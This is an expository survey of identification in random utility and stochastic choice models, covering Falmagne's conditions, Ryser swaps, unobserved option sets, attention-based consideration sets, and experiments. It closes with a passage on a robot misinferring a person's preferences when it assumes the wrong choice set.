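Samuel Fiorini later found a shorter proof, which is the starting point for *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives* (Kono, Saito and Sandroni, 2023). In this proof, each subset of the options, including the empty set, is a point, and a pipe runs from each set to every set that results from removing one option. A ranking is a route through these pipes from the full set to the empty set, removing the best option first, then the second best, and so on. For example, the ranking abcd runs from {a, b, c, d} through {b, c, d}, {c, d} and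 {d} to the empty set.

Let the pipe that removes x from A carry a flow equal to the sum for x and A. At every set between the full set and the empty one, as much flows out as flows in. If a distribution exists, both flows equal the share of rankings that put exactly the missing options at the top. The flows balance even if no such distribution exists, because the choice probabilities from each set add up to 1.

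If no flow is negative, the observer can turn the flows into a distribution over rankings. The observer starts at the full set and follows pipes that carry some flow. Because the flows balance, the route can always continue to the empty set, and the complete route gives a ranking. The observer assigns this ranking a share equal to the smallest flow along the route and subtracts that amount from every pipe on it. The remaining flows still balance, and at least one more pipe is now empty, so repeating these steps eventually uses up all the flow. The shares add up to 1 because that is the total flow out of the full set. They also reproduce the choice probabilities, because the probability of choosing x from A equals the sum for x and A plus the sums for x and every larger set that contains A.

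The proof also shows where uniqueness can fail. With three options, no set has both several pipes in and several pipes out, so the observer can match incoming flow to outgoing flow in only one way. For example, {b, c} has two pipes out but only one in, and {c} has two in but only one out. With four options, flow can reach {c, d} by removing a and then b or by removing b and then a, and it can leave by removing either c or d. The observer sees how much flow each pipe carries, but not how much of the flow from each incoming pipe leaves by each outgoing one.

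Falmagne's theorem assumes that the observer knows the probability of every choice. Kono and colleagues consider an analyst who can estimate from ticket revenue how many people take the bus or the train, but doesn't know how many walk and how many drive. Some of the flows are unknown, so the observer has to check whether any non-negative values for them would balance the rest. Non-negative sums for the bus and the train are still necessary but no longer sufficient, because a sum can now be too large as well as too small. Researchers often combine all the unobserved alternatives into a single "outside option", and Kono and colleagues show that they can miss violations of the model by doing so. The problem is even harder when the observer has only choices from pairs, and mathematicians have been looking for a complete list of conditions without redundant ones since the 1980s.

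### Testing the model on five lotteries

Falmagne's conditions require choices from every option set, so experimenters can test them directly only when there are few options. In *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly* (2020), McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues used five lotteries, which form 26 sets of two or more. Each of the 141 participants chose six times from each set, or 156 times in all, so the researchers could test the model separately for each person instead of pooling everyone's choices.

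Six choices give only a rough estimate of a choice probability. Someone who chooses a lottery half the time, whether it is offered in a pair or a triple, might easily choose it two times out of six from the pair and four times out of six from the triple, which looks like a violation of regularity. McCausland and colleagues therefore calculated *Bayes factors*, which compare how probable a person's choices are under two hypotheses. One was that the person's choice probabilities satisfy Falmagne's conditions, and the other put no restrictions on them.

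They found strong evidence that a large majority of participants satisfied the random utility model, and strong evidence that four did not. This is good support for the model, since choices among five options can violate it in many ways. However, the experiment covered only one kind of option, and choices that satisfy the model may not reveal which distribution of rankings produced them. In *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024) designed a version for whole populations, with 32 kinds of options that include fine art, travel itineraries and pizza toppings.

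### Four options

Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, show how identification fails with an example about city planning. Voters compare four policies: regional high-speed rail (a), local buses and subways (b), congestion charges (c), and bike lanes and pedestrian zones (d). There are four types of voter:

| Type of voter | Ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Big picture" activists | abcd | 1/4 |
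| Incrementalists | badc | 1/4 |
| Suburban commuters | abdc | 3/8 |
| Urban commuters | bacd | 1/8 |

Suppose straw polls show exactly what share of voters would choose each policy from each of the 11 option sets. A planner wants to know how many suburban commuters there are, because a new policy would benefit them.

The polls show that everyone prefers both a and b to both c and d, so the planner can rule out all but these four rankings. They also show that 5/8 of voters choose a from {a, b}, and that 5/8 choose d from {c, d}. The other nine polls add nothing, because voters choose between a and b whenever a set contains both, and take whichever is available when it contains only one.

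We can arrange the four rankings in a table with the poll results as its totals:

| | c above d | d above c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a above b | abcd: 2/8 | abdc: 3/8 | 5/8 |
| b above a | bacd: 1/8 | badc: 2/8 | 3/8 |
| Total | 3/8 | 5/8 | 1 |

The planner knows the table's totals but not the four shares inside it. If everyone who prefers a to b also prefers d to c, 5/8 of voters are suburban commuters. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, the share is 5/8 + 5/8 − 1 = 1/4, since each group contains 5/8 of the voters. Every share from 1/4 to 5/8 fits all 11 polls perfectly, and more voters or more polls of the same kind would not narrow this range.

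The choice probabilities thus determine how common each choice is, but not how choices from different option sets are correlated. The planner knows how many voters prefer rail to buses and how many prefer bike lanes to congestion charges, but not how many hold both preferences.

Caradonna and Turansick credit Peter Fishburn (1998) with the first explicit example of this kind. Lin's *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) points to one that Salvador Barberá and Prasanta Pattanaik published in 1986.

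### Swapping the ends of rankings

The polls give the same results for an equal mixture of abcd and badc as for an equal mixture of abdc and bacd. We get from one mixture to the other by cutting each ranking after its second option and exchanging the lower parts. Such an exchange leaves the results unchanged whenever the two rankings have the same options above the cut, in any order. If an option set contains any of the options above the cut, the choice depends only on the upper parts of the rankings. Otherwise it depends only on the lower parts. The exchange changes neither the mixture of upper parts nor the mixture of lower parts, so every choice probability stays the same.

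Caradonna and Turansick call this a *Ryser swap*, after the mathematician Herbert Ryser, who studied tables of zeros and ones. Each swap moves equal shares of the population from two rankings to the two that result from the exchange. Their main theorem is that two distributions over rankings produce the same choice probabilities from every option set if and only if a finite series of these swaps turns one into the other.

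Sometimes it takes more than one swap to get from one mixture to another that produces the same choices. With six options, an equal mixture of abcdef, baefcd and cdbafe produces the same choices as an equal mixture of abefcd, bacdfe and cdbaef, but they are two swaps apart. Swapping the last four options of abcdef and baefcd gives abefcd and bacdef. Swapping the last two options of bacdef and cdbafe, which have the same top four, then gives bacdfe and cdbaef.

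The theorem lets the observer calculate which distributions of rankings fit the data. The observer finds one distribution that fits, then varies the amounts swapped while keeping every ranking's share from going negative. Linear programming gives the smallest and largest possible values of any quantity of interest, such as the share of a certain type of voter. In the planning example only one swap is possible, so the observer varies only one number.

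If all 24 rankings of four options have positive shares, there are six independent swaps, one for each pair of options that could be the top two. There are 70 with five options and more than 3.6 million with ten.

Some data are still consistent with only one distribution of rankings. If everyone ranks a first and b second, the only unknown is the share of people who prefer c to d, which equals the share who choose c from {c, d}. Christopher Turansick showed in 2022 that the distribution is unique if and only if, among the rankings whose Block–Marschak sums are all positive, each ranking contributes to at least one sum to which none of the others contributes.

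### How many rankings the observer can allow

An observer who wants choice probabilities to always determine a unique distribution over rankings has to exclude some rankings in advance. Chambers and Turansick prove in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* that, with n alternatives, a set of rankings can guarantee uniqueness only if it has at most (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 2 members.

| Options | Possible rankings | Most the observer can allow | Percentage allowed |
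|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 100 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 75 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 42 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 4,098 | 0.1 |

We can find the limit by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent probabilities. A set of k options provides k − 1 independent probabilities, because the last one follows from the others. With four options, the six pairs provide one each, the four triples two each and the full set three, for a total of 17. The shares of M rankings have M − 1 unknowns, because they must add up to 1. Seventeen independent probabilities can't determine more than 17 unknowns, so M is at most 18. Chambers and Turansick prove the general result by counting the independent loops in the diagram of pipes, after adding a pipe from the empty set back to the full set. They also show how to construct a set of rankings that reaches the limit.

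Some assumptions that look demanding are still too weak to meet the limit. If the observer assumes only that no two people have exactly opposite rankings, this excludes half of all rankings. With five options, that leaves 60, which is ten more than the limit allows.

Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee a unique distribution either. The planning example has only four rankings, and the limit for four options is 18, yet the polls don't determine the rankings' shares. If the planner could rule out any one of the four rankings, the polls would determine the shares of the other three. For instance, if there were no urban commuters (bacd), only incrementalists would choose b from the full set, so their share would be 3/8. Only activists would choose c from {c, d}, so their share would also be 3/8, and suburban commuters would make up the remaining 1/4.

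Chambers and Turansick turn this reasoning into a condition that guarantees a unique distribution. In every group of admissible rankings, at least one must contribute to a Block–Marschak sum to which no other ranking in the group contributes. The observer can then read off that ranking's share, subtract it from the other sums and go on to the next ranking. The condition is not necessary for uniqueness. They give an example with eight rankings of eight options in which every positive sum combines the shares of two rankings, so the observer can't read off any share directly. But three of the sums combine the same three shares in pairs, so the observer can start by solving three equations for those three shares.

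The limit applies only when the observer restricts which rankings people may have, but an observer can also restrict how common the rankings are. The logit rule allows every ranking, but under it the choices from the full set determine all the utility differences, which in turn determine how common each ranking is. The rule therefore makes strong predictions about the other option sets. These predictions would fail in the planning example, where no one ever chooses c from {a, c}.

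### Putting options and people in order

Options often have a natural order, such as from cheap to expensive or from safe to risky. When options are ordered by price, a set of rankings is *single-crossing* if we can line up the rankings so that, for any two options, the preferred one changes at most once along the line, from the cheaper to the more expensive. Jose Apesteguia, Miguel Ballester and Jay Lu showed in 2017 that at most one distribution over single-crossing rankings fits any set of choice probabilities.

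The assumption fills in the missing correlation. Suppose the four policies, from most to least expensive, are a, b, d and c. The polls show that 3/8 of voters choose b over a and 3/8 choose c over d. Each group chose the cheaper policy, so each must be the thriftiest 3/8 of voters. These voters are therefore urban commuters (bacd), and everyone else is a suburban commuter (abdc).

But suppose c costs more than d. The voters who choose d over c are now the thrifty ones, and they make up the first 5/8 of the line. The first 3/8 of voters choose b and d, the next 1/4 choose a and d, and the last 3/8 choose a and c. Only 1/4 of voters are then suburban commuters. Reversing the cost order of c and d has moved the answer from the top of the possible range to the bottom, and both answers fit the polls perfectly. So the planner needs a good reason, from outside the polls, to think that cost divides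 the voters.

Single-crossing is also very restrictive. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs can switch only once along the line, so the line has at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings, or 46 for ten options. Some choice probabilities fit a random utility model but no single-crossing one. Caradonna and Turansick therefore propose a weaker condition, *swap progressivity*. The rankings still form a line, but the condition compares two rankings only where they have the same set of options above some point. The next option in the ranking further along the line must then be the same or more expensive. For any given order of the options, exactly one swap-progressive distribution fits any data that a random utility model can explain. If a single-crossing distribution also fits the data, it is the same distribution. *Random utility models with ordered types and domains* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2020) extends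 the ordered-type approach to data that cover only some option sets.

Other rules also select one distribution from the identified set. Elchin Suleymanov's rule requires, roughly, that once we know which options are at the top of a person's ranking, knowing their order doesn't help us predict the order of the rest. In the planning example, the share of suburban commuters would then be 5/8 × 5/8, or about 39 per cent. The rule always gives a unique answer, but it does so by assuming that the correlation is zero, which the planner couldn't check.

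### Lotteries and expected utility

If the options are lotteries and everyone maximizes expected utility, the choice probabilities do reveal the correlations, because they determine a unique distribution of preferences, as Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof for money prizes.

Suppose the prizes are $0, $10, $20 and $30. Each person's utilities can be scaled so that the worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, so people differ only in the utility u of $10 and the utility v of $20. Everyone chooses between a lottery that gives each prize some chance and a slightly altered version of it. The altered version raises the chance of $10 by r and the chance of $20 by s, lowers the chance of $30 by t, and adjusts the chance of $0 to make up the difference. A person keeps the original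 lottery if ru + sv is less than t, so the share of people who keep it is the share for whom this inequality holds.

The observer learns the whole distribution of ru + sv by varying t, and the distribution of every weighted sum of u and v by also varying r and s. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, these distributions together determine the joint distribution of u and v, much as a scanner reconstructs an object from X-rays taken at every angle. The polls in the planning example are like X-rays from only two angles, because no poll combines the comparison between a and b with the comparison between c and d.

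This proof uses infinitely many lotteries, but expected utility can help with just a few. Caradonna and Turansick consider four:

| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| a | $10 or $20, equally likely |
| b | $5 or $25, equally likely |
| c | $10 with a chance of 1/4, otherwise $20 |
| d | $5 with a chance of 1/4, otherwise $25 |

Anyone who prefers more money ranks c above a and d above b, which leaves six rankings. One of them, cdba, conflicts with expected utility. Lottery c is an equal mixture of a and a sure $20, while d is an equal mixture of b and a sure $25, so someone who prefers b to a must also prefer d to c. Excluding cdba makes the shares of the other five rankings unique. If it were allowed, the observer could exchange the lower halves of cdba and dcab to get cdab and dcba, as in the planning example.

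People often violate expected utility, however, and Lin asks whether uniqueness still holds in more general theories. It does in Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion, which adds one number for each person. This number measures how differently the person treats prizes above and below the lottery's overall value. The choice probabilities determine the joint distribution of this number and the utilities.

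Uniqueness fails for *betweenness* preferences, a broader class in which anyone who likes two lotteries equally also likes every mixture of them just as much. Lin's counterexample has three prizes and two equally common preferences that agree on which lotteries are exactly as good as the middle prize. Swapping the parts of these preferences below that level gives two new preferences with the same choice probabilities. The planning example uses the same swap, but with rankings instead of indifference curves. Half the people in the new population prefer lottery p to q and also p′ to q′, though no one in the original population does.

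Weighted expected utility lies between these cases. It gives each prize a weight as well as a utility, and it reduces to expected utility when all the weights are equal. Lin proves that the distribution is unique with three prizes but not always with four or more. The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference, since Jay Lu proved uniqueness for max–min expected utility, in which a person may consider infinitely many probability distributions.

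Choice probabilities also may not show that an observer is wrong to assume expected utility. Lin's 2020 paper describes a population whose choices fit a distribution of expected utility preferences perfectly, although no one in it maximizes expected utility. An observer who applied Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem to those choices would identify a unique distribution of preferences that describes no one in the population.

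### Linking choices by the same person

The planner could avoid these assumptions by asking each voter to choose once from {a, b} and once from {c, d}, and recording the two answers together. The planner would then see directly how the two choices are correlated. A voter who chooses a and d is a suburban commuter.

Such linked data can help even when they cover only a few option sets. In the 2020 paper, Lin considers weighted expected utility with three prizes, without assuming that everyone ranks the prizes the same way. The distribution of preferences is then not unique in general, but it becomes unique if the observer knows how often each combination of choices from three pairs of lotteries occurs.

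This remedy requires each person's ranking to stay the same from one question to the next. That is plausible for a voter who answers two questions in a minute, but not for a single agent whose ranking changes independently before every choice. Suppose the four rankings in the planning example describe Ann's moods, and her mood changes independently between the two questions. She then chooses a and then d with probability 5/8 × 5/8, whatever the correlation within each mood, so recording her choices together gives no more information than recording them separately.

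The observer then needs two comparisons from the same mood. One way to get them is to ask for the best and the worst option in a set at the same time, as in the data Colonius studies. If Ann names a as the best of the four policies and d as the worst, the observer knows what she would have chosen at that moment from 9 of the 11 option sets, all except {b, c} and {b, c, d}. In the planning example, a and b always rank above c and d, so the two answers reveal her whole ranking. The share of abdc is then how often she names a as best and c as worst. From her choices of a single option, the observer could only place that share between 1/4 and 5/8.

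## Option sets the observer or the agent does not fully see

So far we have assumed that the observer knows every option set and that the agent compares everything in it. Both assumptions often fail. A researcher with sales records may not know which products were out of stock, and a shopper may overlook half the shelf. An observer who assumes the shopper turned down everything she didn't buy will infer preferences from comparisons she never made.

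### When the observer doesn't know what was available

Epstein and Patel (2024), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, study a population in which people rank options differently and face different option sets. The observer sees only the share of people who chose each option and wants to know which distributions of rankings could have produced those shares.

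In one of their examples the options are a, b and c. Everyone faced {a}, {a, b} or {a, b, c}, but the observer doesn't know who faced which. Half of the people took a, a quarter took b and a quarter took c. The observer can start by listing what someone with each ranking might have taken:

| Ranking | Might take, if {a} can occur | Might take, if {a} cannot occur |
|---|---|---|
| abc | a | a |
| acb | a | a |
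| bac | a or b | b |
| bca | a or b | b |
| cab | a or c | a or c |
| cba | a, b or c | b or c |

People who rank a first always take a, so they can't make up more than half of the population. The same reasoning applies to any group of options. The share of people who took something in the group must be at least as large as the share whose rankings could never lead them to take anything outside it. Epstein and Patel prove that these conditions are also sufficient if the observer knows nothing about who faces which option set. The identified set is then every distribution of rankings that meets all of these conditions.

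If {a} can occur, up to three-quarters of the population could rank b first. The quarter who took c would rank c first, and everyone else would rank b first, including the half who took a because they had no alternative. If {a} can't occur, b is always available and everyone who ranks it first takes it, so the upper limit falls to one-quarter. If {b} and {c} could occur as well as {a}, any distribution of rankings would fit any shares, because everyone might have had only one option.

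Knowing how option sets relate to rankings also helps. In another of Epstein and Patel's examples, everyone ranks a first, but some people rank b second (abc) and others rank c second (acb). Everyone has at least two options, and a third of people take each one. Those who took b or c must have been choosing between those two, since they would have taken a if they could. So those who took b have the ranking abc, and those who took c have acb. The third who took a could have either ranking, so the share of people with abc could be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3.

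Suppose the observer also assumes that people's option sets don't depend on their rankings. Then the same proportion of each type lacked option a. Since equal numbers took b and c, the two types must be equally common, so the assumption reduces the identified set to a single distribution. The assumption is reasonable if a was missing because of a delivery problem, but not if shops stock what their customers like.

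Epstein and Patel's method also works when the observer is only partly confident in such an assumption. The observer estimates how people with each ranking would choose, but allows that a fraction ε of them might choose in any other way available to them. In this example the best estimate is that two-thirds of each type lacked a. The share of abc then lies between 1/(2 + ε) and (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 48 to 52 per cent if ε is 0.1 and 40 to 60 per cent if ε is 0.5. If ε is 1, the estimate has no effect and the range is again 1/3 to 2/3.

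### Recovering option sets from repeated choices

An observer who sees several choices by the same person can sometimes work out the option sets. Suppose an online catalog shows a and b on its first page, and only some visitors scroll down to c. On their first visit, 12 per cent of people choose c, and 4.8 per cent choose it on both their first and second visits. Everyone who chose c the first time must have seen it, and 40 per cent of them (4.8/12) chose it again. If people who see c choose it with a probability of 40 per cent, then 30 per cent of people must see it (12/0.4).

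This calculation assumes that each person scrolls equally far on both visits, that tastes vary independently between visits, and that how far people scroll doesn't depend on their tastes. If each person's tastes were fixed, everyone who chose c once would choose it again, and the observer would conclude that only 12 per cent of people had seen c and that all of them preferred it. If people scroll further because they like things such as c, the 40 per cent applies only to those keen visitors, and the observer can't use it to predict what would happen if c moved to the first page.

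Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Discrete Choice and Welfare Analysis with Unobserved Choice Sets*, develop a general method under similar assumptions. It requires at least three choices from each person, and the option sets of otherwise similar people must be nested, meaning that for any two sets, one contains the other. The catalog has this property, as do budgets at the same prices and the restaurants within reach of people who live in the same place. The observer doesn't need to know in advance which option sets occur, or how many.

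### When the agent doesn't notice everything

Even an observer who knows which options were available may not know which ones Ann compared. Her consideration set is the part of the option set that she notices. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, give the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results and takes the best item there, although the second page may have one she would like more.

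Without some assumption about attention, any choices fit any preference, because Ann may have noticed only what she chose. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that if she doesn't notice an option, removing it doesn't change what she does notice. They call a pattern of attention that obeys this rule an *attention filter*. The rule holds if Ann doesn't know that an option exists, because she can't react to its disappearance. It also holds if she looks only at the three cheapest suppliers, since removing a more expensive one leaves the same three.

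Suppose Ann takes x when y is available but would take something else if y were removed. If her consideration set had stayed the same apart from y, x would still have been the best option in it. So the removal must have changed what else she noticed, which means she had noticed y. Since she noticed y and took x, she prefers x to y. Her choice of x when y was available would not have shown this by itself.

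Suppose an online grocer lists apples, pears and peaches in that order, leaving out whatever is out of stock. Ann looks only at the first two items listed. She likes peaches best, then apples, then pears.

| Available | Ann notices | Ann takes |
|---|---|---|
| apple, pear, peach | apple, pear | apple |
| apple, pear | apple, pear | apple |
| apple, peach | apple, peach | peach |
| pear, peach | pear, peach | peach |

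These choices violate the weak axiom, because Ann takes an apple when she could have a peach and a peach when she could have an apple. If she noticed every option, no ranking fits her choices. If her attention is a filter, she must have noticed the pear and preferred the apple to it, because removing the pear changed her choice from apple to peach. That leaves three of the six possible rankings. The observer still can't tell where the peach ranks, because Ann might have overlooked the apple when she took the peach.

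*Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) settles that question with a different assumption about attention, that adding rivals never makes an agent more likely to notice an option. With non-random attention, this means that if Ann notices an item, she still notices it when some of its rivals are removed. She took the apple from the three fruits, so she must have noticed it there, and also when only the apple and the peach were available. She took the peach then, so she prefers it to the apple. Both assumptions hold for someone who reads only the first two items on a list. An observer who knew that Ann shopped this way could combine the two assumptions to recover her whole ranking.

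*Bounded rationality* points out that if Ann's choices fit a ranking perfectly, the observer can infer nothing about her preferences from revealed attention. The observer can always suppose that she noticed only the options she chose. This supposition obeys the filter rule, because removing an option she rejected never changes her choice, and it is compatible with every preference. The observer therefore learns about her preferences only from inconsistent choices, whereas under full attention consistent choices allow the observer to infer a ranking.

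Masatlioglu and colleagues also use revealed attention to criticize a rule that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed for judging welfare without a theory of how people choose. By this rule, x is better for someone than y if they sometimes choose x when y is available but never choose y when x is available. Suppose Ann never takes y when x is available, and her choices include these:

| Option set | Ann takes |
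|---|---|
| {w, x, y, z} | z |
| {w, y, z} | y |
| {w, y} | w |
| {x, y} | x |

Removing x from the full set changes Ann's choice from z to y, so she noticed x and prefers z to it. Removing z from {w, y, z} changes her choice from y to w, so she prefers y to z. By transitivity, she prefers y to x. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks x above y, so a policymaker who followed it would give her the worse of the two. She never chooses y when x is available because x somehow diverts her attention from y.

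This conclusion depends on the filter assumption, just as the opposite conclusion depends on assuming full attention. The choices don't show which assumption is right.

### Random attention

Ann may notice an option on one occasion and miss it on another. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, give each option x a fixed probability γ(x) of being noticed, whatever else is available. Ann has one ranking, and takes x if she notices it and notices nothing better:

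P(x from A) = γ(x) × Π (1 − γ(y)), where the product runs over every y in A that she ranks above x.

If she notices nothing, she takes nothing.

Suppose Ann prefers a to b, but notices a with probability 0.3 and b with probability 0.8. She takes a whenever she notices it, and takes b with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56:

| Option set | Takes a | Takes b | Takes neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
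| {b} | | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| {a} | 0.30 | | 0.70 |

She takes b almost twice as often as a, although she prefers a. Choices from {a, b} alone can't reveal her preference, because they would be the same if she preferred b, noticed it with probability 0.56 and noticed a with probability 0.68. She would then take a with probability 0.44 × 0.68, or about 0.30.

Varying the option set separates the two explanations. Removing a raises b's share from 0.56 to 0.80, because Ann sometimes noticed both and took a. Removing b leaves a's share at 0.30, because she took a whenever she noticed it. If she preferred b, removing b would have raised a's share to 0.68, and removing a would have left b's share at 0.56. Manzini and Mariotti prove that in their model, choice probabilities uniquely determine the ranking and the attention probabilities.

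A seller could use the same test on an unpopular product. If customers like the product but rarely notice it, as with option a here, the seller should advertise it, whereas advertising won't help much if they notice it and choose something else.

### What the independence assumption does

The conclusion that Ann prefers a requires that she be equally likely to notice b whether or not a is available. Suppose a and b compete for her attention, and she prefers b. When both are available, she notices only b with probability 0.56, only a with probability 0.30 and neither with probability 0.14. When a is removed, she notices b with probability 0.80, and when b is removed, she still notices a with probability 0.30. These probabilities produce exactly the shares in the table. Removing a increases b's share because it makes b easier to notice, so an observer who assumes independence would wrongly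 conclude that Ann prefers a.

This kind of competition is realistic. Cattaneo and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people were less likely to inspect any particular item when there were more items, even though they inspected more in total. They show how to find every ranking that fits the choice data when the observer assumes only that adding rivals doesn't increase attention to an option. In the example, both rankings of a and b fit, so the observer can't tell under this weaker assumption which one the agent prefers.

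Other failures of independence can be detected in the data. Suppose Ann prefers a and notices it with probability 0.3, but always notices b when she notices a, perhaps because they sit side by side. Her probability of noticing b is still 0.8, so she now takes b from {a, b} with probability 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The observer can estimate her attention to a from how often she chooses it, which gives 0.30, or from the rise in b's share from 0.50 to 0.80 when a is removed, which gives 1 − 0.50/0.80 = 0.375. The two estimates should agree if attention is independent.

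Even if the formula fits, it doesn't prove that attention is limited. Allen (2024), in *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, notes that Manzini and Mariotti's model is formally a random utility model. The shares in the table also fit a crowd of people who notice everything and have different rankings of a, b and nothing:

| Ranking, best first | Share |
|---|---|
| a, b, nothing | 24% |
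| a, nothing, b | 6% |
| b, nothing, a | 56% |
| nothing, then either | 14% |

On this account, most people like b best and would rather have nothing than a. On the other, everyone prefers a to b and b to nothing. The accounts differ on whether people would benefit if someone pointed out a to them, and an observer couldn't tell which is right even after seeing choices from every option set.

### An experiment that made attention costly

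One way to separate these accounts is to vary how hard the same options are to understand. If this affects only attention, the distribution of preferences should stay the same. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, collecting 12,297 choices from 2,135 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

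The researchers used all 31 option sets that can be made from five lotteries with prizes of up to 50 tokens, and added to each set a default that paid 12 tokens for certain. They presented each lottery prize as an arithmetic problem, with strings of five two-digit numbers to add or subtract in the hardest version, three in the medium and one in the easiest. The default needed no arithmetic. Each participant faced either all five lotteries or two option sets with no lottery in common, and chose from each set at all three difficulty levels, starting with the hardest. Participants received a small fee plus the payment from one choice drawn at random, for an average total of $1.09 for about four minutes.

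Participants took the default more often when the arithmetic was harder. Aguiar and colleagues compared two main explanations. One was the full-attention random utility model, with the default as just another option. The other was *logit attention*, a model by Richard Brady and John Rehbeck. It gives every possible consideration set D a weight w(D), including the empty set, and the probability of considering exactly D when A is available is

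w(D) / Σ w(C), where the sum runs over every subset C of A.

Unlike Manzini and Mariotti's model, it allows one option to make another more or less noticeable. Aguiar and colleagues let preferences differ between people but assumed that these preferences don't depend on attention.

This assumption lets the observer estimate attention first. Someone takes the default only if they notice no lottery, so the default's share in each option set depends on attention alone. The observer can calculate the weights from these shares, work out what people would have chosen if they had noticed everything, and then test whether some distribution of rankings fits those hypothetical choices. The calculation fails if people who like risk also read more carefully, because the people who notice a lottery then have different tastes from those who don't.

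The tests gave these p-values. A p-value is the probability of a fit at least as poor as the one observed if the model were true, so a low value is evidence against the model.

| Model | Low cost | Medium cost | High cost | Same preferences at all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random utility | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.90 | below 0.002 |
| Logit attention | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

At any single cost, the evidence against random utility is weak or absent. The last column shows that no single distribution of preferences explains the choices at all three costs if people notice everything, but one does if their attention follows the logit model. If the researchers had used only the high-cost version, they could have fitted a full-attention model, but the preferences they identified would have changed when the arithmetic got easier.

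The simpler Manzini–Mariotti model, in which people notice each option independently of the others, fitted choices only when comparing options took high effort. Perhaps people use simpler rules when comparing takes more effort. The researchers estimate that inattention led 24 per cent of people to choose something other than their favorite when the effort was high, 17 per cent when it was medium and 4 per cent when it was low.

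There are reasons for caution about these estimates. With five lotteries, logit attention has 32 weights, and this flexibility makes its good fit less impressive than a simpler model's would be. The levels of difficulty always came in the same order, so practice may have affected the later choices. The default, a certain 12 tokens, also isn't everyone's last choice. By the researchers' calculations, a sufficiently risk-averse person would prefer it to four of the five lotteries, and the model would wrongly count that choice as inattention. They argue that few participants were so risk-averse. Risk aversion alone also can't explain why the same people took the default more often when the sums got longer.

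### Purchases without varied option sets

Researchers who study markets can rarely add or remove products, so they usually rely on changes in prices or other features, which provide weaker evidence about attention. Allen proves that, if these changes stay within a limited range and don't affect what people notice, a standard model with limited attention and one with full attention can explain the same choices. For example, someone who never buys a product may not have noticed it, or may dislike it so much that none of the observed discounts was big enough.

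In Allen's models, predictions about a price change and estimates of how much it helps or harms consumers are the same with or without full attention. But attention does matter when a government wants to know how much people would gain if everyone noticed a certain health plan. The gain is zero if people have already considered the plan, but under limited attention the data place no upper limit on it, because someone who has never noticed the plan might value it enormously.

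Further assumptions can limit what people's preferences could be. As Epstein and Patel describe it, the method that Levon Barseghyan and colleagues published in 2021 assumes that everyone considers at least a minimum number of options. If there are five insurance plans and everyone considers at least four, a buyer can have overlooked at most one, so the plan they buy must be their favorite or second favorite. If 10 per cent of people buy a certain plan, then at least 10 per cent rank it in their top two. If the minimum is three plans, we can conclude only that at least 10 per cent rank it in their top three.

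Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl look for asymmetries in how buyers respond to prices. If people look at other insurance plans only when their own gets more expensive, raising its price sends some of them to a rival, but cutting the rival's price doesn't attract them because they don't see the cut. In the usual models, which assume people consider every option, the two price changes would have matching effects. Aguiar and Kashaev caution that some models of limited attention, including Manzini and Mariotti's, can also produce symmetric responses, so symmetry doesn't prove that people notice everything. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested their method in an experiment with about 150 people by withholding the known option sets from the analysis and trying to recover them from the choices.

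Evidence from real markets suggests that inattention can be expensive. Aguiar and colleagues cite research on household electricity in Texas, which found that cheap ways of informing customers could benefit them by $100 or more a year. They also cite Barseghyan and colleagues, who found in insurance records that some people bought policies worse than an available alternative, whatever their attitude to risk. No plausible preference explains such a purchase, so it is better evidence of limited attention than a product's unpopularity would be.

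### A robot that misjudges the option set

The same problem arises when a robot learns what a person wants by watching them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

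Suppose the robot initially thinks the flashy pack's utility to the shopper is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower than the plain pack's. If the shopper saw both packs and followed the logit rule, the purchase should raise the robot's probability that they prefer the flashy pack from 50 to 73 per cent. If they saw only the flashy pack, the probability should stay at 50 per cent.

Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who shows a robot a route across a grid. The person cared about reaching a goal, avoiding lava and the time taken, and picked the best route in their option set. The robot was given the value of the goal and inferred the other two preferences from this one route, using the logit rule and an assumed set of routes the person could have shown. The researchers sorted errors in the assumed set by whether it left out some of the person's options, added options the person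 didn't have, or did both, and by whether the best route across both sets was available to the person. They tested 24 examples of each of five kinds of error, on four grids.

They measured the harm as *regret*: how much worse the robot later behaved, judged by the person's true preferences, than it would have if it had known the true option set. Negative regret means that the mistake happened to help.

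| Robot's assumed option set | Person had the best route | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | no | 0.23 |
| Does both | no | 2.06 |

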